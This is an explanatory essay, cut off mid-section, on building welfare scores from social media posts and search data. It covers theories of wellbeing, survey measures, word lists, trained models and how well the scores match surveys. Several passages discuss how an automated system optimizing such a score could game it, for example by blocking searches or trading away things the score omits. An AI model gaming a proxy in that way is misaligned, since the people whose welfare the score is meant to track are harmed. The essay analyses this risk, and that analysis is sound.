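# Online text as a measure of human welfare for AI systems to optimize

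## What a welfare proxy has to do

Since about 2010, researchers, companies and at least one national statistics office have tried to estimate the welfare of whole populations from what people write online. Welfare, or wellbeing, means how well people's lives go for them. Some of these efforts count emotional words in social media posts, some train software on posts from places where survey results already exist, and some track what people type into search engines. Each produces a *text score*, a number for a county, a country or a day that its makers offer as a measure of the population's welfare.

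Most people who build scores from online text want to compare places or follow a trend. An AI system could instead try actions and repeat the ones that raised the score. Whether this would improve anyone's life depends on what the score measures, and on whether it still measures that once the system is trying to raise it.

A text score is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure in place of one that is harder to observe. For example, an investor might count the cars outside a supermarket to estimate its sales. Unlike sales, welfare has no definition that researchers agree on.

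### What welfare might consist in

In philosophy, "welfare" covers only what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) excludes wealth because wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts rival views of what counts as welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user convincing experiences of, say, writing a great novel or bringing about world peace for the rest of her life, without her ever knowing that none of it had happened. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, and anyone who agrees must think that something matters besides how life feels from the inside. The argument is not decisive, because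 a hedonist can reply that our intuitions against the machine are useful habits but poor evidence about what makes a life go well. The case still matters in practice for a text score, because a woman in the machine would give top marks on every survey and, if she could post online, would write cheerful posts that scored well.

Desire theorists say that welfare is getting what you want, so the novel has to exist. Economists favored this view because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, especially when comparing one person's with another's, whereas choices reveal preferences, which can be measured in money. But satisfying some desires does a person no good. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and is always free and available. Taking it satisfies one more desire each day without improving the person's life, yet a system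 that maximized the number of satisfied desires would hand it out. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and others by counting only the desires that a fully informed person would have.

Objective list theorists think that certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. Official statisticians still use such lists. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has settled on ten dimensions of well-being, and IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP* names housing, health, skills, physical safety and social connections among them. Statisticians can measure much of this without asking people how they feel.

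Social scientists often work with a fourth idea, that a person's life goes well if they are satisfied with it. Philosophers have barely discussed this idea, according to a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, which argues that it is a desire theory about one's life as a whole.

### What surveys ask

Surveys measure something narrower, *subjective wellbeing*, which is people's own experience and judgment of their lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the standard guide for national statistics offices, divides it into three parts. *Life evaluation* is a person's considered judgment of her life. *Affect* is her pleasant and unpleasant feelings over a short period, such as a day. *Eudaimonia*, a Greek word for living well, covers the sense that what she does is worthwhile and meaningful.

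Each part has its own question. The main one in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. A second asks how worthwhile people feel the things they do are. For affect, interviewers ask how happy, worried, calm or sad the person felt yesterday, one feeling at a time, because a person can be both very happy and very worried within a day. (The shortest version of the module has room for only one such question, and the OECD gave the place to pain.)

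The most widely used life evaluation question is the Cantril ladder, named after the social researcher Hadley Cantril. Gallup, the polling company, asks it in more than 150 countries. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average answer. In the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) lists Finland first at 7.76 and Afghanistan last at 1.45.

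Psychologists tend to prefer several questions to one. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements. *Satisfaction with Life Scale (2024)* lists them, including "I am satisfied with my life" and one saying that the respondent would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the ratings are added to give a total between 5 and 35. A total of 20 is neutral, and a total above 30 means the person is extremely satisfied.

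These instruments measure different things. Gallup notes that ladder answers track income, while daily feelings go more with time spent in company. The image of the ladder may contribute to the link with income. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) drew the conclusion in their title, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, from the words that 1,581 British adults gave in response to it. The choice of *survey benchmark*, the survey result that researchers use to train or check a text score, therefore matters a good deal. Researchers have often used benchmarks that don't closely match what their text scores measure. Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, describe a review that found six studies estimating the wellbeing of places from posts. All six counted emotional language, which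 is closest to affect, but five checked the result against life satisfaction.

### From one life to a population

Each person reports only their own step on the ladder, so measuring a population's welfare requires combining the answers, usually by averaging them. In a hypothetical village of five people, four stood on step 7 last year and the fifth on step 3, for a mean of 6.2. This year the four stand on step 8 and the fifth on step 1. The mean has risen to 6.6, even though the worst-off villager has fallen nearly to the bottom of the ladder.

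The OECD advises statisticians to publish two figures alongside the mean, and the village example shows why one would not be enough. The share of people at 4 or below is one in five in both years, so it doesn't reflect the fall, while the ratio of the top fifth to the bottom fifth rises from 2.3 to 8. Choosing among these summaries is as much an ethical decision as a statistical one. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total, would call this year better, but someone who gives priority to the worse off could well call it worse. Building a system to raise the mean in effect adopts the utilitarian view.

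Averaging also assumes that one villager's 7 means the same as another's, and that a step up from 3 is worth the same as a step up from 7. Economists originally turned to preferences to avoid comparing welfare between people in this way. Numbered scales encourage people to treat the steps as equal, but nobody can check whether they do.

The average also depends on whose welfare it includes. Suppose the fifth villager never posts anything. Even a text score that measured the other four perfectly would show the village rising from 7 to 8, when the true mean rose by only 0.4, and would miss the one person in trouble. For surveys, the OECD requires a representative sample and does not accept one member of a household answering for another. The UN guidelines also cover people in other countries and future generations, whose welfare a country's choices affect but who cannot answer its surveys or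 post in its towns.

### Why text is attractive

Surveys are the obvious way to measure welfare, but they are slow and expensive. The OECD's shortest module takes about a minute to answer, but every added question costs money and tires respondents, and the OECD wants at least 2,000 respondents, ideally 5,000, for estimates that it can break down by group. The ladder averages in the *World Happiness Report* rest on about 1,000 answers per country per year. Helliwell and colleagues pool three years of answers to rank countries precisely enough, which mutes the effect of any sudden disaster. A sample of 1,000 people spread over the more than 3,000 US counties would leave most counties with no respondents.

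Posts arrive all day from everywhere people use the platform, at little extra cost per post. Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026), in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, compared a Twitter-based index with the World Values Survey, a large international study conducted in each country only every few years. They found just 42 occasions, across 30 countries and a dozen years, on which both sources covered the same country in the same year. The Twitter data for those comparisons came from about 277 million tweets. Kjell and colleagues think monthly estimates for individual counties are within reach. They also point out that, because platforms store old posts, a researcher can go back after a flood or a mass layoff and work out how people in the area were writing before it, which no survey can do. Mexico's statistics office, INEGI, has already built a prototype that maps mood by region.

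The case for using online text is strongest where there is no other information, as may be true for a small town, or for a poor country in a year without a survey. The case for replacing surveys with it is weaker. Iacus and colleagues describe their index as a complement to surveys, since it measures how readily people express wellbeing online rather than how many of them have it.

### How a proxy works and how it fails

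Researchers usually report the agreement between a text score and its benchmark as a *correlation*, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities vary together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. Kjell and colleagues report Twitter-based estimates of life satisfaction in US counties that correlate with government health surveys at up to r = .54, compared with .35 for income. The squares are 29% and 12%, so even the best Twitter estimates leave most of the variation between counties unexplained.

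*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. The word "happy" appears often on January 1 because people wish each other a happy new year, so a count of it has little validity as a measure of that day's mood. A score can lack validity even when its components are consistent with one another. In the Twitter index that Iacus and colleagues tested, the measures of happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety fitted together almost perfectly, but the common factor behind them correlated with its survey counterpart at only .25, with a margin of error that included zero.

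*Nowcasting* means estimating the current value of a statistic before the official figure comes out. Google Flu Trends did this by counting flu-related searches, and could detect an outbreak up to a week before the US health authorities reported it.

The relation between a score and what it should measure can also change over time, which is called *drift*. "Sick" is a complaint from an older user and often praise from a teenager, so if a platform's users get younger, they could seem to be getting sicker. Drift can happen without anyone intending it, whereas *gaming* is deliberately changing the score without changing what it should measure. For example, a city government could run thousands of automated accounts that post about lovely mornings. Such accounts are feasible, since Kjell and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 18% of Twitter accounts were bots.

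*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This familiar version is Marilyn Strathern's. Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives an example from AI benchmarks. Without any intent to cheat, a developer may train a model on public data that include the test questions, which raises the score but may not improve the ability behind it. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the original pattern can be real and still depend on the institutions in force while the data were accumulating.

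### Describing, monitoring, optimizing

The least demanding use of a text score is to describe differences between places. The score only has to put places in roughly the right order, so errors matter little if they are small relative to the differences. Differences between countries are large, with Finland more than six points above Afghanistan on the ladder.

Monitoring one place over time is harder, partly because the differences are much smaller. Helliwell and colleagues compared 2006–2010 with 2023–2025 in 136 countries. Only 21 gained a point or more, and only eight lost more than a point. The fall among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which has alarmed many people, averages 0.86. A proxy that is typically off by half a point could rank countries well but be nearly useless for detecting such a change from one year to the next.

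There is a second reason, which more data would not fix. Places differ in lasting ways, in income, age and schooling, and these leave marks on how people write. Software can learn to rank counties by life satisfaction largely by recognizing the vocabulary of prosperous ones. When a factory closes and half the town is miserable by spring, most of that vocabulary will still be there. Good agreement across counties is therefore compatible with no sensitivity to change at all, and only a comparison of changes with changes can settle the matter. (The ordering is not strict. If people in one county always write more cheerfully than they feel, comparisons with its neighbors go wrong and its own trend line does not.)

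The most demanding use of a welfare proxy is as the target of a system that acts. Monitoring requires the score to follow changes in welfare, whereas a target requires welfare to follow when the system's actions move the score. This has to hold for every action open to the system, including ones that no one had a motive to take before. For example, flu searches rose with flu because sick people looked up their symptoms. An agency ordered to reduce the number of searches could vaccinate people or block the searches, and blocking is cheaper. Years of close agreement between searches and illness would not reveal this risk, because nobody was blocking searches in those years.

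Omissions from the score also start to matter once a system optimizes it. A ranking of counties can ignore pain or loneliness and still be roughly right if these correlate with what it counts. A system optimizing the score may break that correlation by sacrificing things the score omits to increase those it counts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment (2026)* cites a formal result on when every proxy that omits one attribute of human value leads to catastrophe, and *Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* describes conditions under which optimizing a proxy harder goes from useless to harmful.

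Governments already do something between monitoring wellbeing and trying to raise a measure of it. More than half of the OECD's members have built subjective wellbeing into national initiatives, some of which feed into budgets, so officials have a reason to care whether the measure rises or falls. But they use survey answers, act slowly, consult other statistics and answer to voters. An automated system acting on a text score might have none of these checks, and the correlations that researchers normally publish could not show whether it would be safe without them. To test that, researchers would have to raise the score deliberately, using the means the system would have, and then ask the people affected how their lives are going.

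## How posts and searches become a score

To produce a text score, researchers collect posts or searches, attach each one to a place and a date, turn the text into numbers and average the numbers over a population. Every step involves choices that affect the result, even the steps that look clerical. In *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*, Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018) matched 1.78 billion tweets to US counties, using either the coordinates attached to the tweet or the location the user had typed into a profile. They then assigned each user to the county of that user's earliest located tweet. Someone who moved from Detroit to Phoenix in 2011 would have kept counting toward Detroit until the data ended in 2015.

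### Word lists

The simplest pipelines use a list of words that people have already rated for emotional tone. The best-known example is the Hedonometer, a daily happiness score for Twitter built by researchers at the University of Vermont. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (Dodds, Harris and colleagues, 2011) combined the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222 different words. People on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then rated how each word made them feel, from 1 for sad to 9 for happy. Each word's score is the average of 50 ratings. "Laughter" scored 8.50, "truck" 5.48 and "terrorist" 1.30.

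The score of a text is the average rating of its words, weighted by how often each one occurs:

h = Σ(frequency × rating) / Σ(frequency)

Suppose that a whole day's tweets consisted of one ten-word post, "Happy happy birthday, sorry I lost the card you sent." With invented ratings, the sum goes like this:

| Word | Frequency | Invented rating | Frequency × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 2 | 8 | 16 |
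| birthday | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| sorry | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| lost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| I, the, card, you, sent | 5 | 5 each | 25 |
| Total | 10 | | 54 |

The score is 54/10, or 5.4. But the Hedonometer ignores words rated between 4 and 6, because words like "the" are so common that they would dominate the score. Without the five neutral words, the score is 29/5, or 5.8. Dropping them makes the score more sensitive but uses less of the text. Only 3,686 words remain on the real list, and they make up about 23% of the words in tweets. Dodds and colleagues tried many cut-offs and found that the daily series kept nearly the same shape across a wide range, so the exact choice probably matters little.

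A more serious assumption is that a word carries the same feeling wherever it appears. Kjell and colleagues point out that "great" occurs both in "I feel great" and in "I am in great sorrow". In May 2010 the Hedonometer dipped when the television series *Lost* ended, partly because "lost" has a low rating of 2.76. The lowest day in the first three years of data was the day news broke that US forces had killed Osama bin Laden. Most users at the time were American, and this was probably not their unhappiest day in three years.

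Mistakes like these are easy to find because the score is a plain average. When a word's share of the text changes, the score changes by roughly that amount multiplied by the word's rating minus the previous average. With an average near 6, the score drops by about 0.03 if the share of "lost" rises by one percentage point. That is noticeable on this scale. In the sample data in Hedonometer's *API Endpoints*, the score fell from 6.095 on New Year's Day 2019 to 6.007 the next day, with each score based on roughly 150 million words.

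Dodds and colleagues describe their instrument as measuring how people appear to others, and do not claim that it measures what people think or feel. They warn against using it on short texts. They give a tweet from the White House the same weight as any other tweet.

Facebook's Gross National Happiness index counted words too, but without ratings. Its two lists, one of positive and one of negative words, came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a text-analysis program that psychologists use. "Good" and "fantastic" counted the same. For each day, the index took the positive words' share of all words, subtracted the usual share and divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the share normally varies. It then did the same for negative words and subtracted the second result from the first:

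index = (positive share − its mean) / its standard deviation − (negative share − its mean) / its standard deviation

Suppose positive words usually make up 5% of the text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and negative words 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One day the shares are 5.5% and 2.2%. The gap between them has widened from 3 points to 3.3, but the positive share is only one standard deviation above normal and the negative share is two above, so the index is 1 − 2 = −1. Standardizing gives equal weight to equally unusual rises in positive and negative words, however few words are involved. It also sets an ordinary day to zero, so the index can't show whether ordinary days are good. The index rose on national holidays, as one would hope, but Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012) found in *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* that it did not track life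 satisfaction.

### Training on survey answers

A word list depends on somebody's judgment of what happy people write. Researchers can instead learn what they write from places where surveys have already measured wellbeing. They describe each county's tweets with a few thousand numbers, called features, and fit a model that uses these features to predict the county's average life satisfaction in the survey. The model can then estimate life satisfaction in a county that has tweets but no survey.

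The features may be single words or *topics*, which are sets of words that an algorithm groups because they tend to occur in the same posts. *Characterizing Geographic Variation in Well-Being Using Tweets* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), an early study of this kind, used tweets from 1,300 US counties. Words about outdoor activities, spiritual meaning, exercise and good jobs were associated with higher life satisfaction, and words like "bored" and "tired" with lower. Adding topics improved on predictions from age, gender, ethnicity, income and education alone, so the tweets carried some information that the demographic figures lacked, even if talk of good jobs is partly a sign of a prosperous county.

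A model with more features than counties can match the survey results perfectly by fitting noise. In their 2018 study, Giorgi and colleagues had up to 12,000 features and at most 2,041 counties. They discarded features that didn't correlate with the survey results, compressed the rest, and used ridge regression, which penalizes a model for relying heavily on any one feature. To test the model, they split the counties into ten groups and predicted each group with a model fitted on the other nine. The correlation researchers quote for a trained text score is usually between predictions like these and the survey results.

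County averages for life satisfaction in that study ranged only from 3.26 to 3.51 on a survey scale from 1 to 5. The model had to detect differences of a few hundredths of a point in survey averages that contain sampling error.

Using the model in places without surveys assumes that language is related to life satisfaction there in the same way as in the surveyed places. The ten-way test supports this only for counties like those in the study, which all had at least 100 users with 30 or more tweets each. Over 1,000 US counties have fewer such users, presumably the less populated ones. The national map that Kjell and colleagues reproduce fills in missing counties from others with similar populations and economies, so the value for a missing county may not be based on anything its residents wrote.

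### Averaging people instead of posts

Early studies pooled all the words from a county as if one author had written them, so an account that posted a hundred times a day counted a hundred times as much as one that posted once. A 2018 study by Giorgi and colleagues compared this with a two-step average. They calculated a given word's share of each user's words, then averaged these shares over all the users in the county.

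Pooling all the words and averaging by person can give very different results. For example, a county might have 100 accounts, 99 of them belonging to people who each write 100 words and use "tired" once. The other belongs to a shop that writes 90,100 words about its discounts and never uses "tired". In the pooled text, "tired" makes up 99 of 100,000 words, or about 0.1%. The average across accounts is 0.99%, close to the 1% rate for each of the 99 people.

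Averaging the same tweets by person raised the correlation with surveyed life satisfaction from .37 to .47, or from 14% to 22% of shared variance. It also raised the correlation with median income from .73 to .82.

Most of the improvement seems to come from limiting the influence of very active accounts. When Giorgi and colleagues removed the roughly 612,000 users with more than 500 tweets from a larger pooled sample, its correlation with life satisfaction rose from .31 to .44. Removing the same users from the person-level average made almost no difference, evidently because that average counts each user only once.

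Person-level averaging still counts every account as a person, and the 30-tweet minimum excludes people who rarely post. It also doesn't correct for turnover, so if researchers draw a new set of users every month, the score can rise because gloomy users have left the platform. Kjell and colleagues propose following the same users over time and averaging the changes within each person. When they wrote in 2023, the few studies that had tried this were mostly about opioid deaths.

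### Weighting by guessed age and income

Even when each user is counted once, the sample is younger and better educated than the county. Pollsters correct such imbalances by *post-stratification*, which weights each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people over 65 make up 20% of a county but 5% of its Twitter users, each of those users gets a weight of 4. If people under 30 make up 20% of the county and 50% of the users, each gets a weight of 0.4. The method assumes that older people who tweet resemble older people who don't.

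Twitter users seldom state their age, so Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, estimated it from their tweets, along with gender, income and education. They used models trained on posts by people who had reported these traits. The models worked well for age, where estimates correlated with reported age at .86, and for gender, which they got right 90% of the time. They were less accurate for income, where estimates correlated with actual income at only .41, and for education, where they chose the right one of three levels 62% of the time.

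The researchers used these guesses and each county's census figures to compute weights, as a pollster would. The weighting mostly made the results less accurate. Correcting for age cut the correlation with life satisfaction from .445 to .239. Weighting by every combination of traits they tried also lowered the average accuracy across four outcomes, which were life satisfaction, self-rated health, suicide and deaths from heart disease.

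They blamed two problems. The first is that ages and incomes guessed from text cluster too closely around the average of the data used to train the guessing model, so few users are classed as old or rich, and those few get enormous weights. The typical user in the sample had a guessed age of 22, while surveys of Twitter users implied about 29. The second is that some counties have only about 100 users to spread over ten or more age or income brackets. If a bracket contains one user, that person's tweets have to represent everyone in the county who falls in that bracket.

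Giorgi and colleagues made three repairs:

- They stretched the guesses until, for the country as a whole, they matched the mix of Twitter users that the Pew Research Center had found in its surveys.
- They merged neighboring brackets until each had at least 50 users.
- They calculated each bracket's share of the sample as if ten extra users, with exactly the census mix, had joined every county.

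The last correction pulls extreme weights back toward 1. For example, if a bracket has 10% of a county's population but only one of its 100 Twitter users, its ordinary weight is 10%/1%, or 10. Adding the ten imaginary users, one of them in this bracket, raises its share of users to 2/110, or 1.8%, and lowers its weight to 5.5.

With all three repairs and weighting on income alone, the correlation with life satisfaction rose from .445 to .54, which Kjell and colleagues quote as the best result for this survey. The weights also brought the sample closer to the census in age, income and education. However, the researchers chose the traits and settings that gave the highest accuracy on these same counties, so part of the gain may not carry over to new data.

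### Searches

Outside researchers usually get search data as totals, which show how popular a query was in a region during a given week but not who typed it. They therefore can't average by person or guess anyone's age. But people search for things they would never tell their followers, so searches should be less distorted by the wish to look happy.

Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity from the volume of flu-related queries. To estimate wellbeing in a similar way, researchers can choose queries that might relate to how people's lives are going, such as searches for jobs or debt advice, and fit their weekly volumes to weekly survey averages. They can then apply the fitted weights to search volumes from later weeks to estimate wellbeing in those weeks. The economist Yann Algan and co-authors built a wellbeing index for the United States from categories of Google queries, and tested it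 on data they had not used to fit it.

Such a test matters more here than for counties. Five years of weekly surveys provide only about 260 data points, and there are many thousands of possible queries, so some will follow the survey closely by luck. Grouping queries into categories reduces this risk and dampens the effect of a single query that spikes for an unrelated reason. Grouping doesn't help if the reasons for searching change across a whole category. A search for "unemployment benefits" may come from someone who has just lost a job or from someone who has read about a new benefits law, and both count the same in the totals.

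### Language models as coders

A language model can use context to tell what a word means, so it can distinguish "I'm feeling down" from "I'm down for it". It can also sort posts into many categories at once. The Human Flourishing Geographic Index, the Twitter-based index that Iacus and colleagues compared with the World Values Survey, relies on both abilities.

*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts with an archive of roughly 10 billion tweets from around the world, posted between 2010 and July 2023, when Twitter ended the access that academics had used. The archive includes only tweets with location data, which are 1–2% of all tweets. About 2.6 billion of the archived tweets came from the United States and make up the county dataset. An international version now covers 61 countries.

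The researchers based the categories on 46 questions from the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people, and reduced each question to a short label such as "life satisfaction", "loneliness" or "having hope". They told the model that it was a medical professional with expertise in subjective wellbeing, and instructed it to list only the labels that apply to a tweet and rate each one low, medium or high. They used separate prompts for attitudes to migration and perceptions of corruption. Because of the number of tweets, they chose a small version of Meta's Llama, with 3 billion parameters, but the work still took more than a million hours of processor time.

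Without further training, the small model was only 29% accurate. To improve it, the researchers had several larger and smaller models label 10,000 random tweets, and then 12 people rejected the wrong labels. This left 4,581 tweets for training and testing. Rejecting labels is quicker than writing them, but a feeling that every model had missed was unlikely to get into the training data. Trained on about half of these tweets, the model was 76% accurate on the other half. The version that labeled the billions of tweets was trained on 98% of the 4,581 and scored 88%, though on a test set of fewer than 100 tweets.

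One training example is a tweet from somebody complaining that they won't be able to sleep for the rest of the week. The approved answer rates it low on happiness, vitality, optimism, life satisfaction, hope and belonging to society. The tweet is reasonable evidence of a bad week, but much weaker evidence of how the writer judges their life as a whole. This problem comes from how the scores are defined, so a more accurate model would reproduce it more faithfully.

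A "low" rating then counts as −1, "medium" as +0.5 and "high" as +1. There is no milder negative rating. A county's score for a month or a year is the sum of these numbers divided by the number of posts that express the dimension, so it always lies between −1 and +1. Suppose that a county produces 1,000 posts in a month, of which 30 express high life satisfaction and 20 low. The score is (30 − 20)/50, or +0.2. If half of the dissatisfied posts disappear the next month because their writers have stopped posting, the score rises to (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5, even though nobody's life has improved. Iacus and colleagues publish the share of posts that express each dimension alongside the score, so a careful user would see that share fall from 5% to about 4%.

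The index also averages over posts rather than people, so every post from a prolific account counts in full, despite what the 2018 study found about such accounts. Another difficulty is that some counties have few tweets. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (Iacus and Porro, 2025) lists one Wisconsin county with 244 tweets in all of 2018, and only some of those will have expressed life satisfaction.

Scoring dimensions separately reveals patterns that a single happiness score would hide. Iacus and Porro found that people in rural counties express more life satisfaction and people in urban counties more happiness. They also found that happiness fell during the pandemic years while life satisfaction did not. A system that raised one score could easily leave the other unchanged.

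The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. Iacus and colleagues compared their happiness score with another team's index of positive and negative sentiment, which was built with a different language model. The two correlated at .62, so they shared 39% of their variance. Both were derived from the same tweets, so differences in who was posting cannot explain the rest.

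## How well the scores agree with what people report

Comparing two text scores with each other can't show which is closer to the truth, so researchers compare them with surveys across places, over time or between people. A score can do well in one of these comparisons and fail in another. The Hedonometer's word list, which researchers had used to map happiness across US states and cities, ranked counties the wrong way round compared with surveys.

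### Between counties

The largest test covers 1,208 US counties. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared 1.29 billion tweets by 5.7 million users with 1.73 million Gallup interviews, both from 2009 to 2015. Gallup asked people which step of the Cantril ladder they stood on, and whether they had felt happiness, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. The researchers scored the same tweets by several methods, so any differences between the scores come from the methods, not who was posting.

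On both of the best-known word lists, counties whose tweets scored as more cheerful tended to have less satisfied residents. The positive words in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the program behind Facebook's index, correlated with life satisfaction at -.21, and the Hedonometer's list correlated at -.27. Both scores were also higher in counties with poorer health and higher death rates, so the ladder question doesn't explain the mismatch.

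LIWC's negative words did correlate with reported wellbeing in the expected direction, at -.32. Negative language was generally more reliable than positive language, and Jaidka and colleagues conclude that tweets captured the absence of wellbeing more consistently than its presence.

Methods that learn from data did better. The positive score from a classifier trained on posts labeled as positive or negative reached a correlation of .24. A model trained on the Facebook posts of 2,143 people who had answered the ladder question reached .39 on the counties' tweets. Models trained directly on the counties' Gallup results did best, with correlations of .62 for life satisfaction, .51 for happiness and .64 for sadness in counties left out of the training.

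Smaller studies had already given some reason to doubt word lists. Kjell and colleagues describe one in San Diego, where neighborhoods that scored higher on the Hedonometer's list reported worse mental health, though the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. In Turkey, a sentiment score from 35 million tweets did not correlate significantly with the official wellbeing survey of the provinces.

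### "Lol", "love" and "good"

Jaidka and colleagues traced the reversal to a few common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted in the tweets, and all three were more frequent in counties with lower wellbeing. The correlation between "love" and life satisfaction was -.34. "Lol" can signal flirting, irony or sympathy, so it is weak evidence that the writer is happy. The misleading words were especially common in the South and Southeast, where people also use more religious language.

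Some unpleasant-sounding words caused the opposite error. People who rated words for the Hedonometer disliked "taxes", "mortgage" and "deadline", but these words were more common in affluent counties. People with a mortgage, for example, usually own a home. A model trained on survey results learns to count such words as good signs.

Deleting the three common words from LIWC's list moved its correlation with Gallup's happiness question from -.13 to .13. Deleting 15 words, most of them pronouns, from the Hedonometer's list moved its correlation from -.07 to .16. For life satisfaction, the correlations only reached -.06 and .01, so the scores were no longer misleading but were still useless as a measure of it. Even these improvements may be overstated, because the researchers chose which words to delete after seeing how those words correlated with the survey answers in the same counties.

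### What remains after income and education

People in more prosperous counties report higher life satisfaction. An index of income and education correlated with life satisfaction at .59, so any score that tracks prosperity will look like a fair measure of satisfaction. To see how much of the agreement came from prosperity, Jaidka and colleagues recalculated the correlations with income and education held constant, which in effect compares counties that are about equally well off.

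| Score | Correlation with life satisfaction | With income and education held constant |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | -.21 | .02 |
| Hedonometer's word list | -.27 | -.03 |
| LIWC negative words | -.32 | -.05 |
| Sentiment classifier, positive score | .24 | .01 |
| Model trained on Facebook users' ladder answers | .39 | .11 |

The correlations almost disappear. The one for the word "love" alone went from -.34 to -.03. The word lists seem to have failed, and the classifier to have moderately succeeded, mostly because richer and poorer Americans write differently. Regional culture can't fully explain the reversal, because the reversal persisted when the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state.

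The models trained directly on Gallup's results need a different check, since they could have learned anything that predicts the survey results, including prosperity. In the left-out counties, predictions of life satisfaction from income and education alone had a correlation of .59 with the survey results, compared with .62 for tweets alone and .65 for the combination. These correlations correspond to 35%, 38% and 42% of the variance, so adding more than a billion tweets to two census figures explained only about seven percentage points more. The same tweets predicted the index of income and education much better than they predicted life satisfaction, with a correlation of .85.

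Adding tweets improved predictions of people's feelings more than predictions of how they judge their lives. Income and education explained 12% of the variance in happiness, and adding tweets raised this to 27%. For worry, the figure rose from 4% to 28%. The gain was presumably larger for feelings partly because money has less to do with how people felt yesterday than with how they judge their lives, which leaves more variance for tweets to explain.

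A correlation that comes from prosperity can still be informative, because if money improves people's lives, words that are more common in richer counties are evidence of how well people there are living. But tweets add little information about life satisfaction for someone who already has the census figures, and they are less useful for finding poor counties that are doing unusually well than the overall correlation suggests.

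### From one person to a county average

Scores agree much less well with what individuals report. Jaidka and colleagues also recruited 2,321 American Facebook users who had written at least 100 posts and asked them Gallup's questions. The correlation with life satisfaction was .04 for LIWC's positive words and -.02 for the Hedonometer's list. A model trained on other participants' answers reached .26 for life satisfaction, or about 7% of the variance, and only .15 for happiness. Kramer (2010), in *An Unobtrusive Behavioral Model of 'Gross National Happiness'*, supported Facebook's index partly by finding that users' emotional words varied with their life satisfaction. According to Kjell and colleagues, that correlation was weak too, and so was the one in a later study of more than 24,000 users.

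A model that can barely tell satisfied people from dissatisfied ones can do better with counties because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that a person's text score is their ladder step plus a random error so large that the score and the step correlate at only .2. Ladder answers had a standard deviation of about 2.2 steps among the Facebook users, while county averages in Gallup's data had a standard deviation of 0.17. With these figures, counties' average text scores would correlate with their average ladder steps at about .15 with 100 users per county, .43 with 1,000 and .73 with 5,000. The correlation would be low with 100 users because the remaining error would still be much larger than the differences between counties. The median county in the study had about 1,000 Twitter users.

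This works only if people's errors are independent. A local habit of speech gives everyone in the county the same error, which adding more users doesn't reduce. Such a shared error can also reverse a correlation. For example, a prosperous county might have two residents, on steps 6 and 8 of the ladder, who use "love" once and twice per thousand words, while a poorer county has two residents, on steps 5 and 7, who use it three and four times. Within each county, the more satisfied person uses "love" more often. But the prosperous county averages step 7 and 1.5 uses, and the poorer one averages step 6 and 3.5 uses, so the county that uses the word more is the less satisfied one. Across all four people, the correlation is zero.

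Something like this probably happened with the real word lists, whose scores had a correlation with reported well-being that was close to zero across individuals and clearly negative across counties. Jaidka and colleagues looked for the same misleading words among the Facebook users and did not find that pattern, which supports the view that differences between communities caused the reversal.

How people should use a score therefore depends on whether researchers tested it on individuals or on whole areas. A correlation of .62 across counties doesn't mean the model could identify which residents need help, and a word list that worked for individual patients may not work for comparing areas.

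### Between countries

There is less data for countries, and the results are weaker. Iacus and colleagues compared their Twitter index with the World Values Survey using a statistical method that looks for a factor, an underlying pattern that several indicators share. Each indicator has a loading, which shows how closely it follows the factor on the same -1 to 1 scale as a correlation.

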